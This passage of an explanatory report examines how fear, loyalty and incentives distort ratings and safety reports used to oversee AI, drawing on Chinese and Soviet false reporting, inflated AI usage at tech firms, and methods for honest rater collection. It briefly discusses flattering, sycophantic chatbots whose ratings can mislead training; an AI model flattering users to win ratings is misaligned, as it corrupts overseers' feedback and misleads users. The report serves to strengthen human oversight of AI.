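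Kirk and colleagues' results do not justify overriding users entirely, because four weeks with a relationship-seeking model brought no discernible harm to emotional or social health, though no discernible benefit either. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* reports that Altman thinks OpenAI should generally treat its adult users as adults, but that this sometimes means "pushing back on users" to make sure ChatGPT gives them what they truly want.

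The dispute is easier to settle if a developer treats keeping an old model available and training on its users' ratings as separate decisions. Keeping the model available mainly affects the people who ask for it, so their testimony should count heavily. Training on their ratings changes the model for everyone, including people who have never relied on it and might not want a companion. An attached user's rating is therefore weaker evidence for training decisions, unless it passes a further test.

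### Testing whether a preference survives

Those who trust users' own judgement should check that the users have had a real choice. A developer can offer the old and new systems side by side, explain the known risks, and wait several weeks before asking users which one they prefer. Hiding the systems' names helps to separate users' views of quality from their loyalty to one system. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people used unlabelled neutral, flattering and challenging systems in random order, then were asked which they would most like to keep talking to. But a choice made after one session would probably favour the flattering system too much, because Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appealed most at the start.

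Researchers who suspect that relying on the system has shaped a user's ratings can have her rate again after a break. She first rates a set of saved conversations while she is still using the system. She then spends several weeks without it, with some other help available, and rates the same conversations again. People who have never used the system can rate similar conversations for comparison.

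| During use | After the break | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score, even after trying an alternative | The preference does not depend on current use |
| High score | Lower score | Habit, flattery or fear of loss probably raised the first score |
| Modest score | Strong wish to have the system back | The user wants the system without liking it much, so the wish is not approval |

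The timing of the second rating matters because someone who has just lost a system may be reporting distress. The complaints that persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o all came within three days of its removal. The next six months were a different, rough test, because paying users could choose between GPT-4o and its successors. Few people still used GPT-4o daily by the end, but many of those who did had not changed their minds. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the final retirement.

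The most dependent users may also refuse a break or return to the system early, so the people who finish it will look less dependent than the whole group. The developer should report how many users refused or dropped out alongside the scores. It should not ask anyone in a crisis to give up a source of support to get a more accurate rating. Independent evaluators can instead review that person's conversations with their consent. Such evaluators are also needed when a user has come to believe something false, since the user may rate the system just as highly after the break.

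## Recognising false reports that pass up a hierarchy

A test result usually changes before it reaches the person who decides on a release. A tester gives it to a team leader, who combines several testers' findings for a department head, who briefs an executive. A regulator may see only what the executive sends. Each of these people has a superior who judges them by what they report, so they could have reason to alter the message even if they neither fear the AI system nor depend on it.

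False reports are most likely when superiors judge people by reported progress towards a target and have no independent way to check it, bad news can damage a career, and those who report compete with one another. All of these conditions existed in Mao's China and in the Soviet Union, where researchers later recovered figures that officials had hidden. In a milder example from 2026, employees at some American technology companies inflated records of their AI use.

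### Why subordinates agree with their superiors

Subordinates can have a reason to agree with a superior even if nobody threatens them, as Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss wants to estimate some number. An employee can investigate and produce an estimate, which becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the true value. She wants to reward hard work, but she can only judge his estimate by comparing it with hers. Hard work tends to bring his estimate closer to the truth, and so closer to hers, but he can also bring it closer to hers by finding out what she thinks and adjusting his report.

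Suppose a manager believes that a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of test questions, and a tester finds that the rate is 8%. If he gives her opinion and his own evidence equal weight, he reports 5%. A manager who expects this can recover the 8% by doubling 5 and subtracting 2. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) note in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that in Prendergast's model, a superior who allows for conformity in this way does not make systematically biased decisions. She still loses information, because she rarely knows exactly how much the tester has guessed about her opinion. A wishful manager does worse, because she hopes that 2% is right and so accepts the 5% or even suspects the tester of exaggerating.

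Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagree, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can in theory secure both hard work and truthful reports. Overcoming Bias objects instead that a sensible boss in the model would hide her opinion until the reports were in, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. One explanation is that their own bosses will think better of a manager whose staff agree with her. An executive who announces a launch date before the safety tests are finished likewise reveals the boss's opinion, *B*, to every tester.

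### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Mao first attacked the senior colleagues who had urged caution, including Zhou Enlai, and made them confess their mistakes in public meetings. He promoted enthusiasts, and several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. Officials therefore knew what Mao believed and what happened to people who contradicted him.

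On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan province claimed a record wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others soon claimed more, and the claimed record rose to 2,394 jin three days later, 4,353 on 18 June, 5,103 on 30 June and 8,585, about 64 tonnes per hectare, on 22 September. Claims for rice rose from 3,275 to 60,437 jin per mu in eight weeks.

Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with later corrected figures. All 22 had overstated their output. Jilin, which specialised in heavy industry, overstated its harvest by only 13.4%, while Shandong overstated its harvest by 307.8%, reporting 50 million tons of grain when it had harvested about 12 million.

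Mao and his colleagues did not believe all of this. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Like the wishful manager, the leaders discounted the reports by far too little.

They then acted on the remaining error. Mao worried about how to handle a surplus and proposed sowing less grain, and the area sown fell by about 10% in 1959. Output fell by 15% that year, yet China exported a record 4.16 million tons. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

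Beijing had few other sources of information. The state had closed the private grain markets, so Beijing could not detect shortages from rising prices. The press printed claims of record harvests, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. Even the statisticians worked for local governments. The national director of statistics, Xue Muqiao, advised his provincial directors to report whatever would please their provincial leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

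### Comparing what officials did with what they reported

The corrected harvest figures prove that the reports were false, but they don't show who knew this at the time. Provincial officials might have believed their own claims, or Beijing might have known about the famine and let it continue. Fan and colleagues had no record of what anyone believed, so they inferred it from what each level of government did with its grain.

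1. They found a decision that each level controlled. Beijing set the amount of grain that each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain collected from peasants to sell back to hungry villages, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing.
2. They measured the famine without using the original reports. Their four measures were the corrected fall in grain output, official death rates compiled long afterwards, the number of survivors born in each year according to the 1990 census, and deaths of young children recorded in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women.
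3. They tested, for each year from 1954 to 1966, whether harder-hit provinces sent away less grain or returned more to their villages. They allowed for differences in population, rainfall and other factors.
4. They checked how Beijing had behaved in earlier emergencies, when it was better informed.

The table gives their results for the first measure. Each figure is the change associated with a harvest 100 tons below its 1955 to 1957 average.

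| Year | Grain returned to villages | Grain sent out of the province |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 22 tons more | 28 tons less |
| 1956 (floods) | 26 tons more | 29 tons less |
| 1959 (famine) | 15 tons more | No clear change |
| 1960 (famine) | 11 tons more | No clear change |
| 1961 (famine) | 5 tons more | 12 tons less |

In the flood years, Beijing took less grain from provinces with bad harvests, but it did not do this in 1959 and 1960. By the measures based on deaths and births, the provinces that suffered most in 1959 even sent out more grain than usual. Yet provincial officials were already returning more grain to their villages, as though they knew about the shortage, even while they reported plenty. The result for grain returned in 1959 is weaker using official death rates but strong using the other three measures.

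The test is limited because a government's actions reflect its priorities as well as its knowledge. A government that knew about the famine but preferred to keep exporting would have produced the same pattern of transfers. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely because the peasants were Mao's base of support, the famine badly weakened him within the party, and he reversed most of his policies once he acknowledged it. But they also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had got worse. So Beijing had some warning, but accepted the false reassurance it wanted.

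In late 1960, after learning of mass deaths in the prefecture of Xinyang, Mao asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. He apparently no longer trusted the people whose job was to inform him.

### Whether false reports or rigid quotas caused the famine

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain much of the famine without assuming that anyone lied. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to survive. Food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that, surprisingly, death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person.

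Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the harvest failed. For example, planners who want to leave every peasant 250 kilograms of grain might expect 300 kilograms per person in one region and set a quota of 50, and expect 400 in a richer region and set a quota of 150. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 240 and 320, the quotas leave peasants in the poorer region with 190 kilograms each and those in the richer region with only 170.

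Because the harvest reports were unreliable, Meng and colleagues also estimated output from weather, soil and other data not known to have been manipulated, and found the same pattern. They calculate that rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of famine deaths. They also note that the central government blamed local lying after the famine to protect its own reputation, which is a reason to be cautious about that explanation.

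Fan and colleagues reply that the system was not always rigid. Quotas moved with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They also say that from 1958 the state based its quotas on forecasts for the coming year instead of fixed past yields. If so, exaggeration both hid the shortfall and raised quotas, so the two explanations partly overlap. Neither rules out the other, because the quota mechanism leaves more than half the deaths unexplained.

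Better information will help someone who oversees AI if false reports are the problem, but not if the decision is already fixed. For example, a developer that has promised customers a model on a certain date may launch it then even if every tester is honest.

### Plan fraud in the Soviet Union

Soviet managers also had to meet output quotas, called plans. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his salary. Inventing output to fill the gap was so common that Russian had a word for the invented part, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

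Harrison (2010) studied two sets of archival records in *Forging Success*. One summarises 59 trials, with 163 defendants, from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947. The other covers 88 proven cases, with 454 people accused, that the Communist Party investigated between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give a percentage, the invented output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases, although emigrants had told earlier researchers that large deceptions were rare. Only 39 of the cases include that figure, and the authorities probably selected the more serious cases for their files.

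A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its plan for the month, but it did not finish until 15 September. It therefore started September's work late. It reported that plan complete on 2 October but did not finish it until 15 October. Its reported output for the first half of October was zero. The provincial party secretary knew about the shortfall but told the director to catch up quietly. The scheme was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers grumbled that they had not earned it.

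In 1958, officials in a rural district were short of dairy products, so they had farms buy butter from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms delivered the butter to the state, which counted it a second time. The farms lost money on every kilogram.

#### Why detection failed

Buyers were best placed to notice a fraud. A factory that received 70 tons of steel instead of the 100 it was due could see the shortfall. But it would need the same supplier next month, and Harrison (2016) explains in *pripiski (plan fraud)* that buyers kept quiet to preserve the supplier's goodwill or because they feared worse treatment. People harmed by a false report may not expose it if they depend on the person who made it.

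Local party and government officials often joined in, because they shared the credit for a fulfilled plan. The average trial had about three defendants and the average party case about five, though one case involved 76 people. Whistle-blowers usually complained about colleagues and immediate superiors, who were close enough to retaliate.

Harrison also looked for signs of frauds that nobody caught. Of the 59 trials, 37 had one or two defendants and only six had three to five. He suggests that medium-sized groups escaped most often, because they had enough members to support one another's stories but not so many that someone would talk. He infers this from missing cases, and the shortage of medium-sized groups is much less obvious in the party records.

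Punishment for fraud was severe during the 1946 crackdown, when most offenders went to prison and the courts sentenced four people to death. At other times it was mild. Four out of five party cases ended in reassignment or something lighter, investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven, and the penalties had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Skilled managers were valuable, and punishing them for missing an impossible target could mean admitting that the target was impossible. A former ministry official remembered that "everyone is checking up all the time", but the checks seldom led to penalties that would have deterred anyone.

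#### When promises outbid each other

Fraud came in waves, and the largest peaked in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted his country to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised extravagant amounts of meat, Khrushchev praised his promises publicly, and other provinces made similar ones. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, and officials counted the same deliveries repeatedly as they circulated between provinces. One province could buy enough meat from its neighbours to keep such a promise, but the provinces could not all do this at once. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

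Harrison compares the affair to a financial bubble because people watched one another's claims instead of checking whether the meat existed. The same thing had happened with Chinese wheat in 1958. In both cases the leader had endorsed the early claims, so anyone who reported an ordinary result looked like a failure.

### Inflated AI usage at Amazon and Meta

In 2026, several technology companies tracked how many tokens each employee used. Tokens are the small units of text that a model processes, so token counts measure how much work an employee gives to AI but not whether that work is useful. In May, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and that some staff had set AI agents to do needless tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the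 counts would not affect performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were looking at them anyway. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

A Meta employee created a similar leaderboard, which covered more than 85,000 people and recorded 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely calculates that these tokens would have cost $900 million at public prices, though Meta probably paid much less. Engineers at Meta told him that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. An engineer at Microsoft who was fairly new and worried about job security described asking AI to build features and then throwing them away. The engineer did this only to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI".

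*When Less Is More* (2026) documents the same behaviour in more detail at a medical-device company. Only 14.8% of about 5,000 employees had ever tried the company's AI assistant, so the company required everyone to submit 200 queries a month or pay a penalty. Among those who used the assistant at all, 12% then submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Soviet managers who falsified their reports also stayed close to their targets. In the 16 cases where Harrison could see what a fraudulent manager had claimed, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Claiming more would have invited a higher target the following year.

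The superiors in these companies also had reasons to believe the numbers. Roytburg (2026) points out in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all invested heavily in the technology they were urging employees to use. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and had become 5 to 10 times more productive. Bosworth may have been right, but the ranking could not distinguish that engineer from a colleague who was wasting tokens.

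Employees who ran pointless tasks were not making a false claim about the AI, as someone filing a false safety report would be, but their usage figures mislead anyone who treats heavy use as approval. That would have been a mistake at Amazon, where staff mocked the company's AI coding tool in an internal chat channel and called its output "slop", according to 404 Media's *'Sloppenheimer'*. The usage records could also distort training. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted more usage so it could train its next coding model on the logs, though nobody at Meta had said so. If that was the plan, many of the logs would have shown people doing work they did not want done.

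#### How quickly the companies noticed

Meta's leaderboard disappeared about a day after the technology publication The Information wrote about it. Amazon closed its own within weeks of the first press reports. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that Amazon's leaderboard had been introduced with "good intentions" but had led people to inflate their usage at the company's expense. Amazon switched to measuring how regularly developers used AI for meaningful code. Uber, which had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, capped employees' AI spending (Fortune, 2026). By July, ABC News was reporting that the fashion for using as many tokens as possible was fading because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites reports that Meta then put less emphasis on token counts in employee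 evaluations and that Amazon told its engineers to be more selective about using AI.

These companies took months to correct the figures that had misled them, whereas Beijing took about two years to respond to the famine. A free press helped the companies, and so did having to pay for usage, because each false unit cost money that the finance department could see.

### How far this carries over to AI oversight

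None of these cases involved safety reports inside an AI developer. They show how such reports could become false, but not how often this happens. The extreme cases also depended on dangers that an AI tester does not face, such as prison or a political purge.

Milder pressure can also distort reports. Prendergast's model requires only that a superior rewards people based on her own judgement, and the Amazon case suggests that employees will respond to monitoring they only suspect. AI developers often set targets and launch dates. Their testers usually know what result the company wants, and a team that delays a launch may look worse than one that doesn't. Outside testers and business customers who notice a fault but need the developer's cooperation are in much the same position as the Soviet buyers who stayed silent.

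The biggest difference is that an AI developer does not control all the information about its products. Customers can switch to a rival if a model is poor, journalists can publish leaks, and competitors and academics can test any model that is on sale. An employee whose warning is ignored can find a job elsewhere. These checks should catch the faults that users run into every day much better than any check Beijing had.

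Outside checks work less well for rare or hidden dangers. A model that helps someone build a weapon once in ten million conversations may satisfy every customer until it happens, so sales figures wouldn't reveal the risk. Outsiders also can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. Rivalry can make reporting worse if companies compete to announce the safest model. An outside auditor paid by the developer may have the same reasons as its staff to give good news. A regulator who receives only the developer's own summaries of an unreleased model is in much the same position as Beijing in 1959, when the central government relied on local officials' inflated grain reports.

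### Signs that reports may be false

The historical cases suggest several patterns to look for. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What it could look like in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claims outbid each other | Chinese wheat, Riazan's meat | Each team reports a lower failure rate than the last, though nobody has changed the model or the safeguards |
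| Results sit just above the target | Soviet plans, the 200-query rule | Many safety scores land slightly past the level needed for release |
| Success arrives at the deadline and then stops | The Cheliabinsk tank factory | A team closes dozens of faults in the last week and reopens them after the launch |
| What people do locally contradicts what they report | Grain that provinces returned to villages | A team certifies an agent as safe but won't let it near its own email |

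Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. Failure rates fall when teams learn from one another, and people finish work just before deadlines. An overseer who notices a sign should examine the original test records or repeat a few tests before concluding that anyone was dishonest.

The most informative check is to compare what people do with what they report, because this can reveal what they know as well as whether their figures are wrong. An overseer can adapt the method that Fan and colleagues used. She chooses a precaution that the reporting team controls and that takes time or causes inconvenience, such as how often it reviews an agent's actions by hand, or which of its own files the agent may open. She then checks whether the team takes more of these precautions with some systems than with others it has rated equally safe. Amazon staff gave this kind of evidence while adoption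 figures were climbing. One told the Financial Times that the security configuration of the company's new agent tool "terrifies me", and was unwilling to let it work unsupervised.

Someone checking a team's reports also needs to know what precautions the team took with earlier systems. Extra precautions with the current system reveal little if the team took them with every earlier one, including those that proved harmless, but they are a warning if it took them only with systems that later caused trouble.

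The check could do harm if overseers used it to punish people. Provincial officials who returned grain to starving villages risked a penalty if Beijing found out, and Fan and colleagues think this is one reason they returned too little. A test team that expects its precautions to count as evidence of a false report may stop taking them. An overseer can reduce this risk by looking for patterns across many teams and by promising not to penalise anyone for being careful.

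## Collecting ratings from people under pressure

A false report at the top of an organisation may begin with a false rating. Whoever collects the ratings can remove some of the pressure to give one by choosing who asks for a rating, who can see it, what to tell raters, how to pay them and how to check their answers.

### Who asks

Users rarely give feedback unprompted. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". A developer that wants more has to ask for it, and the easiest way is to have the chatbot ask for a score at the end of the conversation. These scores could be too high, because people soften criticism when they give it directly to the person they are criticizing.

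Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people rate a computer more favorably when that computer asks for the rating. In their first experiment, 30 people took a short lesson and a test on a text-only computer, which then praised its own teaching. Ten rated the computer's performance on that same computer, ten on an identical one in another room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than the other two groups. A second experiment, with 30 people and a computer that spoke, had the same result. The computers could not punish anyone, so politeness is a more likely explanation than fear.

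Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original averages as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. This gap of about one and a half standard deviations is very large for a psychology experiment, and groups of ten are too small to measure an effect reliably.

Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *Media Equation Revisited*, tested a more lifelike machine, an animated on-screen figure called Max. After talking with Max for ten minutes, each of 63 people rated it in one of three ways: by answering questions Max asked, on paper in front of Max, or on paper in another room. People who answered Max's questions rated it as more competent than those who filled in the form in front of it. The other three scales showed no such difference, so this could be a chance result.

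Larger replications have mostly failed. Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people, and the average was 5.7 whichever computer asked. She suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. She also mentions that people today may assume two computers share their data, and so might have been polite to both. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, a 2020 study with robots, which also failed.

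There appears to be no replication with a current chatbot. The gap is serious because chatbots are newer than desktop computers, talk much more like people and may remember what a user said about them. The nearest evidence comes from *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), in which an AI interviewer questioned people who had just used a chatbot. Many gave a perfect 5 when asked for a score. Scores that a program derived from their interview answers were more spread out, and many were 1 or 2. This suggests that a bare score hides complaints, but the same interviewer collected the scores and the answers, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been franker with someone else.

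#### People hold back more with other people

Having a human interviewer ask the questions would probably make the problem worse. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss a survival problem by text with a partner whose replies were scripted. Students who believed the partner was a person made an average of 11.9 friendly, assertive, deferential or hostile remarks, compared with 2.8 among those who believed it was a program.

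Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used the same recorded voice to interview 40 students for a mock job. The students smiled more and filled more silences when the researchers described the voice as human rather than as a computer. Their ratings of the interviewer did not differ reliably with the description, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. Students told they had got the job rated the interviewer as more likeable and better at recognising their strengths. Users may similarly rate an assistant according to whether it gave them the answer they wanted.

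Survey researchers have found that people admit more about sensitive subjects to a computer than to an interviewer. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001) tested whether people would admit less to a friendlier computer. They showed some of their 3,047 respondents a photograph of a researcher and addressed some by name. Neither change affected how many embarrassing facts, such as drug use, people admitted. A plain form on a separate page is therefore a sensible default, and a little friendly wording is unlikely to make people less candid.

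### Who can see the answer

Joinson (1999), in *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, gave people personality questionnaires on the web or on paper and told some of them to answer anonymously. Anonymous participants gave fewer socially desirable answers. They also reported higher self-esteem and less social anxiety, so anonymity did not simply make them more negative. Participants were describing themselves, and a rater who criticises a product faces different risks, but the direction of the result fits Kuran's argument for the secret ballot.

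Removing names from the ratings is rarely enough to protect raters, because a rater with a permanent worker number can still gain a reputation for being difficult. An outside firm should hold the names, pay the raters and give them new codes for every batch. The ratings must also stay out of any log or memory that the AI system can read.

Averages can expose people too. Suppose a developer learns that three testers gave a model an average of 5 out of 10, and two of them mention that they gave it 7 and 6. The third must have given it 2. The firm can prevent this by releasing averages only for groups of ten or more people.

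When raters are anonymous, the developer cannot follow one rater from batch to batch to spot carelessness, so the outside firm has to check for it. The developer also can't ask a rater what she meant by a puzzling score unless the firm passes on the question.

### What to tell the rater

Raters' beliefs about a system can also change their judgements, without any threat or reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) showed this with clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group of participants first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other left more room for error.

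People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The control group did not differ clearly from either of the other groups. The experiment therefore shows that two opposite introductions can lead people to give different ratings, but it does not show that every briefing distorts ratings.

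An example adapted from the paper shows why an honest rater's belief matters. An agent can stop safely and earn 0, or take a risk that earns 10 if its next move is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. If it makes the right move with probability *p*, the risk is worth 20*p* − 10 on average. A rater who thinks *p* is 0.8 values the risk at 6 and prefers it to stopping. If *p* is really 0.4, the risk is worth −2, and her honest preference trains the agent to do something harmful.

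Dandekar and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by *δ*, the trained agent loses at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*). Here *γ* is the weight the agent gives to each future step relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.9, an error of 1 could cause a loss of up to 10.

A developer that introduces a model as its safest yet may raise the ratings without frightening anyone. Saying nothing also affects the ratings, because raters then rely on advertising, news reports or the last model they used. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and showing them the current system's behaviour again as training proceeds. Whoever collects the ratings should give every rater the same description and leave out the launch date, the result the developer hopes for and which answer came from the new model. They can test the description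 by giving a small random group a different one and comparing the scores.

The rating page should also not suggest an answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data and found that workers who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it is plausible, since disagreeing takes more effort. If an AI judge has already scored an output, the rater should give her own score before she sees the judge's.

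### How to pay raters

Developers often hire raters through crowd-work platforms, which can stop offering a worker tasks at any time. Pay varies widely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2023 Time report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic, and a 2024 SFGate report on a lawsuit accusing the data company Scale AI of widespread wage theft. Raters for *Elephant in the Room* (2024) earned 5 cents per rating, which comes to $9 an hour at the expected 20 seconds each.

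Paying per rating can itself pressure raters to approve. Suppose raters earn 5 cents per rating, each rating takes 20 seconds, and the form requires a two-minute explanation only for low scores. Each low score then costs the rater 30 cents in lost pay. The collector can remove this penalty by paying for time or by requiring equally long explanations for high scores.

#### Selecting raters who agree

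Whether raters keep the work can also depend on their agreement. OpenAI, for example, selected raters for agreement early on. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's early RLHF research instead picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Anthropic hoped a large, varied group would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully filtered one. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's.

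Fear can raise agreement among raters, so a manager who watches only the agreement rate may mistake the effect of fear for an improvement in quality. Suppose 30% of raters privately think an answer is harmful. If all raters are honest, two random raters will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If half of the critics are afraid and call the answer harmless, only 15% of raters call it harmful, and agreement rises to 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%.

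Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that data workers in insecure jobs put complying with the client ahead of giving their honest opinion, to avoid financial penalties. A review can show that the problem recurs in different settings, but not how many ratings it changes. Guaranteeing raters a fixed period of work, whatever scores they give, removes the most obvious reason to comply, but whoever collects the ratings still needs a way to dismiss people who click at random.

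### How to check the answers

#### Known-answer items

A known-answer item is a question whose answer the collector has already settled, mixed in with the real questions. Dandekar and colleagues included two. One compared a car driving normally with a car that hit a guardrail, and the other compared a car driving normally with one that ran a red light. They dropped everyone who did not strongly and confidently prefer the good driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed this and the other quality checks.

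Test items with planted faults catch raters who aren't paying attention. They catch frightened raters only if the planted fault looks like a real one, since a rater who recognises the test will answer it correctly and go on approving everything else. The planted faults should be matters of fact, such as a wrong drug dose, and someone outside the developer should choose them. If the developer marks raters on questions of taste, it will teach them to match its own opinion, as the boss does in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

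Repeating a question later in the session tests whether a rater is consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The collector should report results with and without the raters it removes. This test can't show that ratings are honest, however, because someone who approves everything out of fear is also consistent.

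#### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

Many judgements have no settled answer to check them against, and economists have designed payment rules for such cases. In peer prediction, a rater's bonus depends on how well her report predicts the report of a peer, another rater who judged the same output.

Suppose past data show that when one rater sees a fault, a second rater sees it too 70% of the time, and when the first sees none, the second sees one 20% of the time. The collector treats a report of a fault as a prediction, *q*, of 0.7 that the peer will report one, and a report of no fault as a prediction of 0.2. It then pays

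100 × (1 − (*x* − *q*)²) points

where *x* is 1 if the peer reports a fault and 0 if not.

| Rater's report | Peer reports a fault | Peer reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91 points | 51 points |
| No fault | 36 points | 96 points |

A rater who has seen a fault, and expects her peer to be honest, earns an average of 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 points by reporting it. If she hides it, she earns 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 96 = 54. A rater who has seen no fault earns an average of 84 by saying so and 59 by inventing one. In both cases, a rater earns 25 points more by reporting honestly, even though the collector never learns whether the fault was real.

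The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, works without past data. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The scoring rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. For example, if 30% of raters call an output harmful when the typical prediction was 15%, each of them earns log₂(30/15) = 1 point. The 70% who call it harmless, against a prediction of 85%, lose about 0.28 points each. The rule relies on people's tendency to think that their own opinion is more common than others think it is. It therefore needs many raters, and few of them will understand the arithmetic.

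Raters can defeat both rules by agreeing on a false answer. In the peer prediction example, honest raters earn 82 points on average, because they see a fault in 40% of outputs. If they all always report no fault, each earns 96. They don't need to arrange this if they all know which answer the developer would like.

Fear can produce the same result even if raters don't plan it. If half of the raters who see a fault hide it, an honest rater's chance of finding support falls from 70% to 35%. She then earns 65 points by reporting the fault and 75 by hiding it. The rule starts to reward hiding a fault once more than about 36% of the raters who see it do so, which makes the rule less reliable when raters are under more pressure.

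One variant pays raters for agreeing about the same output and deducts points for agreeing about unrelated ones. A group that always reports no fault then earns nothing, but it could still profit from another shared rule, such as marking down every long answer.

The bonus is also small compared with what a rater could lose. If a point is worth a tenth of a cent, she earns an extra 2.5 cents per rating by being honest. A one-in-20,000 chance of losing $500 of future work would cancel out that gain. Payment rules are therefore more useful against laziness than against fear, and should be a lower priority than anonymity and job security.

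### A recommended set-up

The table describes a setup for collecting 10,000 ratings from ordinary crowd workers. It assumes pay of $9 an hour, as in *Elephant in the Room*, but allows 40 seconds per rating. Specialists such as doctors would cost far more.

| Choice | Recommendation | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A plain form on a separate page, never the system under review | Some programming, and fewer replies because some users will not open the page |
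| Who sees the answer | An outside firm keeps the names, changes the codes for each batch and releases averages only for ten or more people | The firm's fee, and slower follow-up questions |
| What raters hear | One factual description with known limits, no launch date and no hint of the hoped-for result | A few hours of writing, repeated whenever the system changes |
| Pay | An hourly wage for a guaranteed period, and equal explanations for high and low scores | About $1,000, compared with $500 at 5 cents per 20-second rating, plus wages for some poor raters until their period ends |
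| Checks | 1,000 known-answer items chosen by outsiders and 500 repeated questions | About $150, plus the cost of replacing ratings from people who fail |
| Honesty bonus | Peer prediction on 1,000 ratings, only where most raters already seem willing to criticise | About $80, and time to explain the rule |

Collectors on a small budget should start with the separate form and the neutral description, which cost almost nothing. When raters could lose their jobs, the outside firm and the guaranteed period of work matter more than any of the checks.

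## Estimating how much criticism evaluators withhold

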